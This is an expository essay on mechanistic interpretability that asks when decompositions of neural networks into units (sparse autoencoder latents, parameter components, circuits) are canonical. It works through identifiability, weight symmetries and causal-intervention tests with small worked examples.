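# When is a decomposition of a neural network into units canonical?

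## What would it mean for a network's units to be canonical?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by dividing it into units they can study one at a time. The network isn't already divided into these units, so researchers have to choose a method for dividing it. A different method usually gives different units, and so does the same method with a different setting or random start. A decomposition is *canonical* when the network and a stated criterion together determine the units, up to differences that everyone agrees do not matter. If no decomposition is canonical, any list of a network's parts depends partly on the choices of the person who made it.

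### Weights, activations and mixed neurons

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers called a weight matrix, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. Each entry in a list is a neuron. An analyst can therefore decompose either the activations, which represent information about the input, or the weights, which determine what the network does with it.

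Neurons look like ready-made units, and early researchers hoped to use them that way. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that this hope failed because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such behavior is not necessarily caused by faulty training.

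*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the usual explanation. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than $d$ features if their directions are only nearly at right angles. This is called *superposition*. It causes interference, since reading off one feature also picks up a little of others. Sparse features interfere less because they are rarely present together. The paper demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. In superposition, the feature directions cannot all line up with the neurons, so a single neuron takes part in representing many features.

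### What the two families of methods produce

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It rebuilds each list of activations $x$ from a large learned dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each entry $i$ of the dictionary is a *latent*, with a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$ that is zero on most inputs. The term $b$ is a constant offset. Training reduces the reconstruction error, while a penalty or hard cap keeps the number of active latents low. Researchers look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to work out what it represents. Nothing in the network determines the dictionary size $m$. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.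 A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. As Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out, a network's parameters amount to one very long vector with no obvious division into parts. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

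$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix called a *subcomponent*. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that a subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v_c$ the incoming activations contain and adds that much of the direction $u_c$ to the output. A learned score from 0 to 1, the *causal importance*, estimates how much the network needs each subcomponent on a given input. Subcomponents that work together, perhaps across several matrices, can form a *parameter component*. A parameter component is a candidate for a *mechanism*, which is a part of the computation that the network can use on some inputs and not on others.

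### Unique, complete and atomic

Both families give lists of units, and researchers now tend to judge such lists by the standard that Leask and colleagues set. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is *unique* if no rival set would do as well, *complete* if it leaves out nothing that the network's function requires, and *atomic* if none of its units divides into smaller units.

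Atomicity is the least obvious of these, and the paper illustrates it with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. One dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and another might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both are complete. The six-latent dictionary needs two active latents for every coloured shape, while the nine-latent one needs only one, so it is sparser even though its units are compounds. Training an SAE for sparsity can therefore favour units that are not atomic. The paper also reports compounds in a real dictionary, such as a latent for Einstein that breaks up into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

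Each of the three properties is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying all three at once is hard. The architecture fixes the list of neurons, and that list omits no activation, but its entries mix meanings. Bushnaq and colleagues mention the option of treating the whole network as a single component, which involves no decomposition. The resulting list is complete, and it is the only possible list with one entry, but it is uninformative. Atomicity also requires a standard for when to stop dividing. "Blue" looks indivisible next to "blue square", but an analyst could divide it further into hue and brightness. Leask and colleagues say that they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

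### Identifiability, and a template for the question

In statistics, the precise notion of uniqueness is identifiability. A statistical model has parameters $\theta$, and each setting of them gives a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over the data. The model is *identifiable* if different settings always give different distributions, so that $P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2}$ only when $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. Unlimited data would then determine the parameters. This condition can fail harmlessly. For example, a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ depends on $\sigma$ only through $\sigma^2$, so $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$ give the same curve. The model is therefore identifiable only up to the sign of $\sigma$, and requiring $\sigma$ to be positive makes it fully identifiable.

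*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards for validity. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that treats explanations as equivalent if their differences are harmless. Evidence can then determine which equivalence class the answer belongs to without determining which member of the class it is.

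Applied to decompositions, this gives a template with four slots:

- a network $f$, together with the inputs on which the analyst studies it;
- a class $\mathcal{D}$ of allowed decompositions, for example all SAE dictionaries with 10,000 latents;
- a criterion that selects some members of the class, such as the lowest value of a training loss;
- an equivalence relation $\sim$, which states which differences between two decompositions do not count.

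$S(f)$ is the set of decompositions in $\mathcal{D}$ that meet the criterion. The decomposition is canonical if $S(f)$ is not empty and $d \sim d'$ for all $d, d'$ in $S(f)$. The requirements of completeness and atomicity are part of the definition of either $\mathcal{D}$ or the criterion.

The template adapts a definition from *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026). The definition asks whether any two parameter settings that minimise a model's loss on a given data distribution produce representations that agree, within a small error $\epsilon$, after some transformation, such as a rotation or a reordering, from a specified group. Allowing for error is realistic, but unlike equality up to a rotation, being within $\epsilon$ is not an equivalence relation, because a first solution can be within $\epsilon$ of a second and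 the second within $\epsilon$ of a third while the first and third are further apart.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats two SAE dictionaries as the same if they differ only in the order and sign of their entries. It requires two trained SAEs to have matching directions and also to activate matching latents, at nearly the same strengths, on the same inputs.

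The choice made for any one of the four slots can make the answer trivial. If the equivalence relation is loose enough, every decomposition is canonical. If the class contains only the list of neurons, that list is canonical. A claim that some units are canonical therefore has little content until the person making it fills all four slots, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from people filling them differently or leaving one blank.

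### A two-by-two example

The smallest interesting weight matrix is the 2-by-2 identity, which passes its input through unchanged. Here are three ways to write it as a sum of two rank-one matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

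$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

There are infinitely many more, since any two output directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ that do not lie on one line give one. If $U$ is the matrix with columns $u_1$ and $u_2$, and $v_1^{\top}$ and $v_2^{\top}$ are the rows of $U^{-1}$, then $u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top}=UU^{-1}=I$. So requiring the parts to be rank-one and add up to the weights does not determine them, even if their order is ignored.

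Suppose we also want a decomposition to need as few parts as possible on each input, and every input lies on one of the two axes, so it has the form $(a,0)$ or $(0,b)$. The first decomposition then needs only one part on each input, because the other outputs zero. The second splits $(1,0)$ into $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, and needs both parts on every nonzero input. The third needs one part for inputs on the horizontal axis and two for inputs on the vertical axis. The first therefore uses the fewest parts, and a short check shows that no other two-part decomposition ties with it, except the same one with its parts in the other order. It is canonical relative to this criterion and these inputs.

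The result depends on the inputs as much as on the matrix. If the inputs lie on the two diagonals instead, the criterion selects the second decomposition, even though the weights are the same. If they form a round cloud around the origin, every decomposition needs both of its parts on almost every input, so the criterion doesn't single one out.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a criterion has one best answer is a mathematical question. A few lines of mathematics answer it in the example above, but it is much harder to answer for SAEs on real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls identifiability a stubborn issue for SAEs. It attributes the problem to dictionaries whose entries point in similar directions, so that several sparse combinations of entries can give the same activations.

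Whether training finds the best answer depends on the optimisation, and is a separate question from whether that answer is unique. Even when the dictionary is known, finding the best sparse combination for an input is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. An SAE replaces that search with one quick, nearly linear step, which Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect is too simple to reproduce the usual solutions. Two runs can therefore disagree even when there is a single best answer. In the two-by-two example with a round cloud of inputs, there is no single best answer, but a procedure that always starts from the coordinate axes would return those axes every time, and the runs would agree only because of the procedure. The definition by Nelson, Fumero and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data and perfect minimisation.

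A method can return the same answer every time without finding parts that the network really has. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish *statistical* identifiability, where every solution is the same up to the agreed transformations, from *structural* identifiability, where every solution is also correct. Correctness requires consistency, because solutions that differ by more than these transformations cannot all be right. On a real language model, researchers can check only consistency, because nobody has the true list of units to compare with. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues also define the correct answer in terms of hidden factors in the process that generated the data, such as a biological variable behind a microscope image. A network may represent the world in some other way, so a method that recovered those factors might still not have found the network's parts.

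Some authors doubt that the question about real parts is well posed. For Joshi and colleagues, identifiability is about what is "invariantly recoverable, not about what entities exist". Bushnaq and colleagues argue that components with all the properties their training aims for would be strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that this requires first accepting, as a philosophical matter, that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. In a toy network, the researcher knows the mechanisms in advance and can compare the components with them, whereas for a language model the existence of such mechanisms is an assumption. A reader who rejects that assumption can still ask whether a criterion has one best answer and whether training reaches it.

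### Candidate criteria, and what depends on them

The literature offers several criteria that might determine the units. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's input-output function unchanged, so differences due to symmetry are natural ones to ignore. Causal faithfulness requires that removing or altering units change the network's output in the way the decomposition predicts. Under sparsity, a decomposition is better when fewer units are active on any one input. Stability under a larger dictionary requires that units survive when the analyst allows more of them. Agreement across seeds requires that training runs return the same units when they differ only in the seed, the random number that determines the starting weights. Under shortest description, the best decomposition is the one that takes the fewest bits to state in a chosen code. In the template, symmetry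 belongs to the equivalence relation, while seed agreement tests a method's output after the fact and cannot by itself determine which of two stable answers to prefer.

Many purposes don't require canonical units. Someone who wants to make a chatbot more polite needs a direction that works, and it doesn't matter if another works equally well. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need only predict behaviour or allow control of it, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and look for whatever stays the same across training runs.

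Claiming that a model has no feature of some kind requires a complete list of its features. A feature's absence from one dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks it. Comparing models is also harder without canonical units. If two runs of a method on the same model give different units, then differences between the units found in two models may come only from the method.

Targeted edits fall somewhere in between. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the part of a small language model involved in predicting emotions, without first showing that their decomposition was the only one. Deletion requires a more complete decomposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) notes that current parameter decomposition methods are designed to reproduce the output with as few components as possible, so if a network holds two copies of a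 mechanism, the decomposition can omit one. In a toy network designed to contain such redundancy, the decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. Of two decompositions of a real language model, one appeared to capture everything relevant, while the other showed preliminary signs of missing redundant mechanisms. An engineer who used an incomplete decomposition to erase a fact could delete every component it identified and still leave a working copy in the network.

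## Which differences between two decompositions should not count?

Two analysts who list the same neurons in different orders have found the same parts. A network's symmetries, which are changes that leave its computation the same, produce other differences that should not count. If a method's units depend on any of these differences, the computation does not determine those units.

### Changes that cancel out

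Consider one layer of hidden neurons. Neuron $j$ has input weights $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and output weights $a_j$, and the layer's output is

$$y=\sum_j a_j\,\phi(w_j^{\top}x+b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so neurons can trade places as long as each keeps its own weights.

Other symmetries depend on $\phi$. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. It follows that

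$$\tfrac1c\,a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w_j^{\top}x+c\,b_j)=a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^{\top}x+b_j).$$

In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 changes the weights and the neuron's activations but not the network's function. Older networks often used tanh, an S-shaped function for which $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. In those networks, flipping the signs of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights also leaves the network's function unchanged.

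Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, have much more freedom. The activations $x_m$ at position $m$ give a query $W_Qx_m$, and those at position $n$ give a key $W_Kx_n$ and a value $W_Vx_n$. The match between query and key determines how much of the value reaches position $m$, by way of an output matrix $W_O$. The weights therefore matter only through two products, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_OW_V$. For any invertible matrices $M$ and $S$, the replacements

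$$W_Q\to MW_Q,\quad W_K\to (M^{-1})^{\top}W_K,\qquad W_V\to SW_V,\quad W_O\to W_OS^{-1}$$

leave both products as they were.

Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which inserts a rotation $R_{m-n}$ between query and key, determined by the distance between their positions. The score becomes $x_m^{\top}W_Q^{\top}R_{m-n}W_Kx_n$, and $M$ cancels only if it commutes with these rotations. RoPE rotates coordinates in pairs, so $M$ may only rotate and rescale each pair separately, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the free numbers in $M$ from 16,384 to 128, while $S$ keeps all 16,384.

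The residual stream is the running list of activations to which each transformer layer adds its output. In many models, rotating the stream throughout the network, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the network's output unchanged. This works because each layer first applies RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its overall size, and a rotation doesn't change that size. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so a general rotation requires merging the gains into the next weight matrix. Without that step, the changes that still preserve the output are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, which *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) covers. For models with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average, *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) finds that the rotation must leave the all-ones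 vector in place.

### When a function determines the weights

Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for one hidden layer of tanh neurons, reordering and sign flips are normally the only ways for two networks to compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for networks of the form

$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\tanh(b_ix+c_i).$$

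The theorem requires the network to be *irreducible*, meaning that no $a_i$ or $b_i$ is zero and no two neurons have the same pair $(b_i,c_i)$, even after a sign flip. No smaller network of this kind computes the same function as an irreducible one. An irreducible network with three neurons has exactly $3!\times2^3=48$ equivalent weight settings.

Reducible networks have many more equivalents. If two neurons have the same input weight and bias, only the sum of their output weights matters, so output weights of 1 and 2 have the same effect as 5 and −2, or as a single neuron with 3. The function therefore doesn't even determine the number of neurons. Randomly chosen weights have zero probability of giving a reducible network, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that trained weights aren't random, and that training may tend to produce reducible networks because they are simple.

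Fefferman and Markel announced a similar theorem for tanh networks of any depth in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993), and Fefferman gave the full treatment in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). The output for every possible input determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and all the weights, up to reordering and sign flips. The conditions are again generic. Every weight and bias must be nonzero, the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value, and the ratio of the weights from one neuron to two neurons in the next layer must not equal certain simple fractions.

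The proof extends the network's input from real to complex numbers. On the complex plane, tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, so each first-layer neuron has a row of these points, and their spacing gives the size of its weight. For a neuron in the next layer, infinitely many such points cluster around each of the earlier ones. The number of levels of clustering gives the network's depth, and the pattern at each level gives the weights there. The method requires exact outputs, so it isn't a practical way to recover a network from a finite set of measurements.

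The results for ReLU networks are weaker. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, for every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons each, some region of weight space contains only networks whose functions determine their weights up to reordering and rescaling. Elsewhere, there can be hidden symmetries, which are other changes to the weights that leave the function the same. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce them. A simple example has two neurons in the second hidden layer with positive biases and only positive input weights. Their inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, so both neurons are always on and behave linearly. A small invertible mixing of the two, undone by the next weight matrix, then has no effect on the output, so the function doesn't uniquely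 determine either neuron.

In Sussmann's setting, removing all redundant neurons is enough to make the weights unique. Grillo and Montúfar show that this fails for deep ReLU networks. They construct regions of weight space where no smaller version of the network could compute the function, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing it. They also prove that there are regions where removing redundant neurons is enough, but their theorems don't establish which kind of region a given trained network is in. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that a general description of the symmetries is still missing for networks with more than one hidden layer.

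For a single attention layer, Tran and colleagues prove that the function determines the number of heads and, up to the symmetries above, their weights. The matrices must have full rank, and different heads must attend differently, which without RoPE means that no two heads share the same $W_Q^{\top}W_K$. If two do, their contributions add up as those of duplicate tanh neurons do, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) merges them into one head in its canonical form. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states that individual heads are not uniquely identifiable. This is too strong under the conditions of Tran and colleagues, because the function then determines each head's two products, even though the head's coordinates are arbitrary.

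The attention theorem allows any list of real vectors as input, but the first layer of a language model receives only vectors built from a finite vocabulary. Two layers could therefore agree on every input the model ever receives and still differ on other inputs. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists identifiability as an open problem for deep networks with ordinary attention.

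### Known weights do not give known parts

Even a complete theorem of this kind would leave the units open, just as knowing the identity matrix did not settle how to split it. Attention heads raise the same problem. If $o_k$ is the $k$-th column of $W_O$ and $v_k^{\top}$ is the $k$-th row of $W_V$, then

$$W_OW_V=\sum_k o_kv_k^{\top}.$$

Inserting a matrix $S$ generally changes the individual terms but not their sum. A head's seventh value dimension, for example, is therefore not a natural part of the network, but the product $W_OW_V$ is at least a candidate. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) takes this product as the basic object. Dividing it further requires a criterion.

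The symmetries do restrict which criteria are reasonable. Let $g$ be a symmetry that turns the weights $\theta$ into $g\theta$. A method passes the invariance test if its units for $g\theta$ are its units for $\theta$, transformed by $g$. Passing doesn't guarantee a unique answer. If a rotation leaves both a matrix and its input distribution unchanged, a criterion that ignores rotations can't choose between a decomposition and its rotated copy. This is why the identity matrix had no best decomposition when its inputs formed a round cloud.

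### The test applied to sparse autoencoders

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, write the usual SAE objective as squared error plus a penalty on the strengths of the latents. In the notation used so far, with $\hat x$ for the reconstruction, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i(x)|\Big].$$

Rotating the residual stream activations and every dictionary direction by the same rotation $Q$ does not change the objective. The strengths stay the same, and so does the reconstruction error, because $\lVert Qx-Q\hat x\rVert=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert$.

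Rescaling hidden ReLU neurons can change which latents an SAE learns without changing what the network computes. If a neuron's activation becomes 10 times larger and its outgoing weights become 10 times smaller, the network's output stays the same, but the same relative error in reconstructing that neuron adds 100 times as much to the SAE's squared-error loss. Suppose an SAE has one latent and no offset, and the activations of two neurons are $(1,0)$ on half of the inputs and $(0,2)$ on the other half. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best latent reconstructs the second neuron, because missing the first adds less error. After a tenfold rescaling of the first neuron, $(1,0)$ becomes $(10,0)$, and the best latent reconstructs the first neuron instead.

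The problem is worse inside an attention head, because $S$ can stretch and mix the value dimensions in any invertible way. An SAE trained on a head's values therefore measures its error in arbitrary coordinates. One fix is to measure the error after the next matrix, where $S$ has cancelled out. A transcoder that replaces a whole layer already does this. Its input and target both lie outside the layer, so rescaling the hidden neurons doesn't change its objective.

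A trained network comes with particular scales, and a defender of SAEs could rightly reply that an analyst can take these as given. But the scales may have little to do with the function the network computes. For example, weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours the rescaling of each neuron in which the vector of input weights and bias has the same length as the vector of output weights. A dictionary that depends on this balance may be canonical for the trained weights and still partly reflect the choice of optimiser.

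Dhor and Chen look for a quantity that no change of coordinates can affect. They treat the layers as steps in time, fit a linear map that carries a set of measurements from one layer to the next, and keep its eigenvalues, the factors by which the map scales certain special directions. They prove, under stated assumptions, that enough data determine these eigenvalues except for their order. But principal components, the directions of greatest variance, were better than the special directions at predicting what happens when parts of a model are missing. Dhor and Chen conclude that the eigenvalues are a fingerprint of a model and not a legible decomposition of it. Invariance is worth requiring of a decomposition, but a quantity can easily be invariant without dividing the model into parts.

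### The test applied to parameter decomposition

What follows is an independent derivation from the definitions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, so it has no authority beyond its own steps. Their method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask between 0 and 1 and trains the masked network to reproduce the original output. It also masks the remainder, $\Delta$, so the masked weights are

$$W(m)=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^{\top}+m_\Delta\,\Delta.$$

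Each symmetry described above, applied to one weight matrix, has the form $W\to AWB$ with $A$ and $B$ invertible. For a single subcomponent this gives

$$A\,(u_cv_c^{\top})\,B=(Au_c)(B^{\top}v_c)^{\top},$$

which is again a rank-one matrix. A decomposition of the old weights thus turns into a decomposition of the new ones with the same number of subcomponents, and with the same masks $W(m)$ becomes $AW(m)B$.

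The masked outputs also stay the same. For the rescaling of ReLU neurons, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of positive factors. With any masks $m$ on the input weights and $m'$ on the output weights,

$$W_{\text{out}}(m')\,D^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(D\,W_{\text{in}}(m)\,x+Db\big)=W_{\text{out}}(m')\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{in}}(m)\,x+b\big).$$

The factors cancel for any mask values, because each mask is just a number that multiplies a term. $M$ and $S$ in attention cancel in the same way, as do rotations of the residual stream. The importance and frequency penalties depend only on the causal importances, so they don't change as long as the network that predicts the causal importances can adjust to the new activations.

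The squared penalty that Bushnaq and colleagues add to keep the remainder $\Delta$ small is the one term that depends on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates turns $\Delta$ into $A\Delta B$. Rotations, reorderings and sign flips preserve its squared size, but stretching does not. Scaling one ReLU neuron up tenfold multiplies the penalty on its row of the input matrix by 100 and divides the penalty on its column of the output matrix by 100. The penalty then favors moving the remainder from one matrix to the other, even though the rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged.

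If the subcomponents add up exactly to the weights, then $\Delta$ is zero in every version of the network and the failure is harmless. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, $\Delta$ had a small effect but was not zero. With every subcomponent fully on and $\Delta$ left out, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72, the level that the original model had reached after about 82 percent of its training compute. That model uses GELU, which is smooth and similar to ReLU but lacks its exact rescaling symmetry. The symmetry between values and outputs still applies, so multiplying all of a head's value weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the model's output the same but changes the penalty. Measuring $\Delta$ by its effect on the output would avoid the problem.

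Besides causal importance, Bushnaq and colleagues use a more local measure of how active a subcomponent is, $\lVert u_c\rVert\,v_c^{\top}x$. For subcomponents of a value matrix, this number changes when $S$ stretches $u_c$, so how the subcomponents rank can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### One function or one trained network?

"Canonical" could mean that any two networks with the same function have the same units, up to symmetry. It could also mean only that the weights of one trained network determine its units. Where the recovery theorems hold and a method passes the invariance test, the two readings agree, because the same function then implies the same weights up to symmetry. They come apart where the theorems fail. Here are two ways to compute the larger of two numbers with three ReLU neurons:

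$$\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$$

$$\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$$

The first network starts from $a$ and adds the amount by which $b$ exceeds it, while the second starts from $b$. No reordering or rescaling turns one into the other, and no network with one hidden layer can compute the same function with fewer neurons. The theory for such networks does not fully cover this example. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, reports that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on at the same boundary, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ do.

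On the first reading, an analyst would have to treat the two networks as equivalent and ignore whether either has a unit for "$b$ exceeds $a$". But deleting the first neuron makes one network return $a$ and the other return $b$. Researchers who want to know how a network works, or to edit it, care about this difference, so the second reading suits them better. However, it complicates comparisons between models, because two models that behave identically could have different canonical units, and both lists would be correct.

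Evidence on whether trained networks differ this way is indirect. Tran and colleagues retrained parts of a network several times from new starting weights, used the known symmetries to align the results, and checked whether the loss stayed low along the straight line between two sets of weights. Much of the apparent distance was arbitrary. In one experiment, they replaced the first attention layer of an image model trained on CIFAR-10. Reordering the heads alone left 78 percent of the original rise in loss along the line, and aligning the matrices inside each head as well reduced it to about 9 percent. But when they retrained entire models, the low-loss line appeared only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or on large text collections such as WikiText-103. The large models may have learned different algorithms, or the alignment may have missed a symmetry or failed to find the best match.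 Tran and colleagues say they know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

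## Do causal tests leave only one explanation standing?

The two networks for $\max(a,b)$ give the same outputs, but deleting a neuron affects them differently. Researchers use interventions like this to test whether an explanation is causally faithful, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of the interventions. This test rules out many explanations that fit the outputs. But in networks small enough to check the candidates systematically, it almost never leaves only one.

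### How the test works

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. To test a circuit, researchers remove everything else, run what is left, and count how often its answer differs from the whole network's. Even if the answers never differ, researchers still have to work out what the circuit's neurons compute.

An *alignment* connects the network to an algorithm that a person can read. It assigns each intermediate variable of the algorithm to a group of neurons, and states which activations of that group stand for which value of the variable. The standard test of an alignment is to swap activations between inputs. Researchers run the network on a source input $s$ and record the activations of the group $H$ that stands for a variable $V$. Then they run it on a base input $b$, overwriting $H$ with the recorded activations.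 They make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. With $N$ possible inputs, the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA}(V)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{Alg}_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=\mathrm{Net}_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

If the IIA is 1 for every variable, the network responds to each of these swaps exactly as the algorithm does.

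### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding explanations. Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret it, or choose an algorithm and then look for where the network implements it. To see how many explanations each strategy allows, they trained very small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

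For the circuit-first strategy, they listed every circuit in the network and ran each one alone. Of these, 85 made no errors. They then went through those 85 layer by layer, looking for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations given the labels of the neurons feeding into it. Where several gates fitted, they counted each as the start of a separate interpretation. This gave 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

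For the algorithm-first strategy, they tested two ways of computing XOR. With $\lor$ for "or", $\land$ for "and" and $\lnot$ for "not", these are

$$(A\lor B)\land\lnot(A\land B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(A\land\lnot B)\lor(\lnot A\land B).$$

The *not-both* algorithm, on the left, checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The *two-cases* algorithm, on the right, checks separately for each way exactly one input can be 1. The search through groups of neurons found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

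### One network, two algorithms

A hand-built network, slightly smaller than the trained one, shows how this can happen. Its first hidden layer has three neurons:

$$p=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B),\qquad q=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1),\qquad c=\mathrm{ReLU}(A).$$

The second layer has two:

$$r=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-2q+c-1),\qquad t=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-2q-c).$$

The network answers 1 if $r+t$ is greater than one half, and 0 otherwise.

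| $A$ | $B$ | $p$ | $q$ | $c$ | $r$ | $t$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To align the not-both algorithm, let $p$ stand for "at least one" (true when $p$ is 1 or 2) and $q$ for "not both" (true when $q$ is 0). With $(1,1)$ as the base, the answer is 0. Overwriting $q$ with its value from $(0,0)$, which is 0, gives $r=2$ and $t=1$, so the answer becomes 1. The algorithm also gives 1, since "at least one" is still true and "not both" has become true.

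The same holds for every other swap. If $q=1$, then $p-2q$ is at most 0, so $r$ and $t$ are both 0. They are also both 0 if $p$ and $q$ are 0. If $q=0$ and $p$ is at least 1, then $r$ is positive when $c=1$ and $t$ is positive when $c=0$. The network's answer is therefore 1 exactly when "at least one" and "not both" are true, whichever inputs the values came from, so the IIA is 1.

The two-cases algorithm aligns with the second layer, where $r$ stands for $A\land\lnot B$ and $t$ for $\lnot A\land B$. The answer is 1 exactly when at least one of $r$ and $t$ is 1, so every swap gives the result the algorithm predicts, and the IIA is again 1.

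Both algorithms pass because the test only involves neurons that stand for a variable in the algorithm being tested, and each algorithm leaves out the layer that the other describes. In this network the two aren't really rivals, since a longer account could include both layers. But a researcher who had tried only one of them would have got a perfect score and no sign that the algorithm left out a layer.

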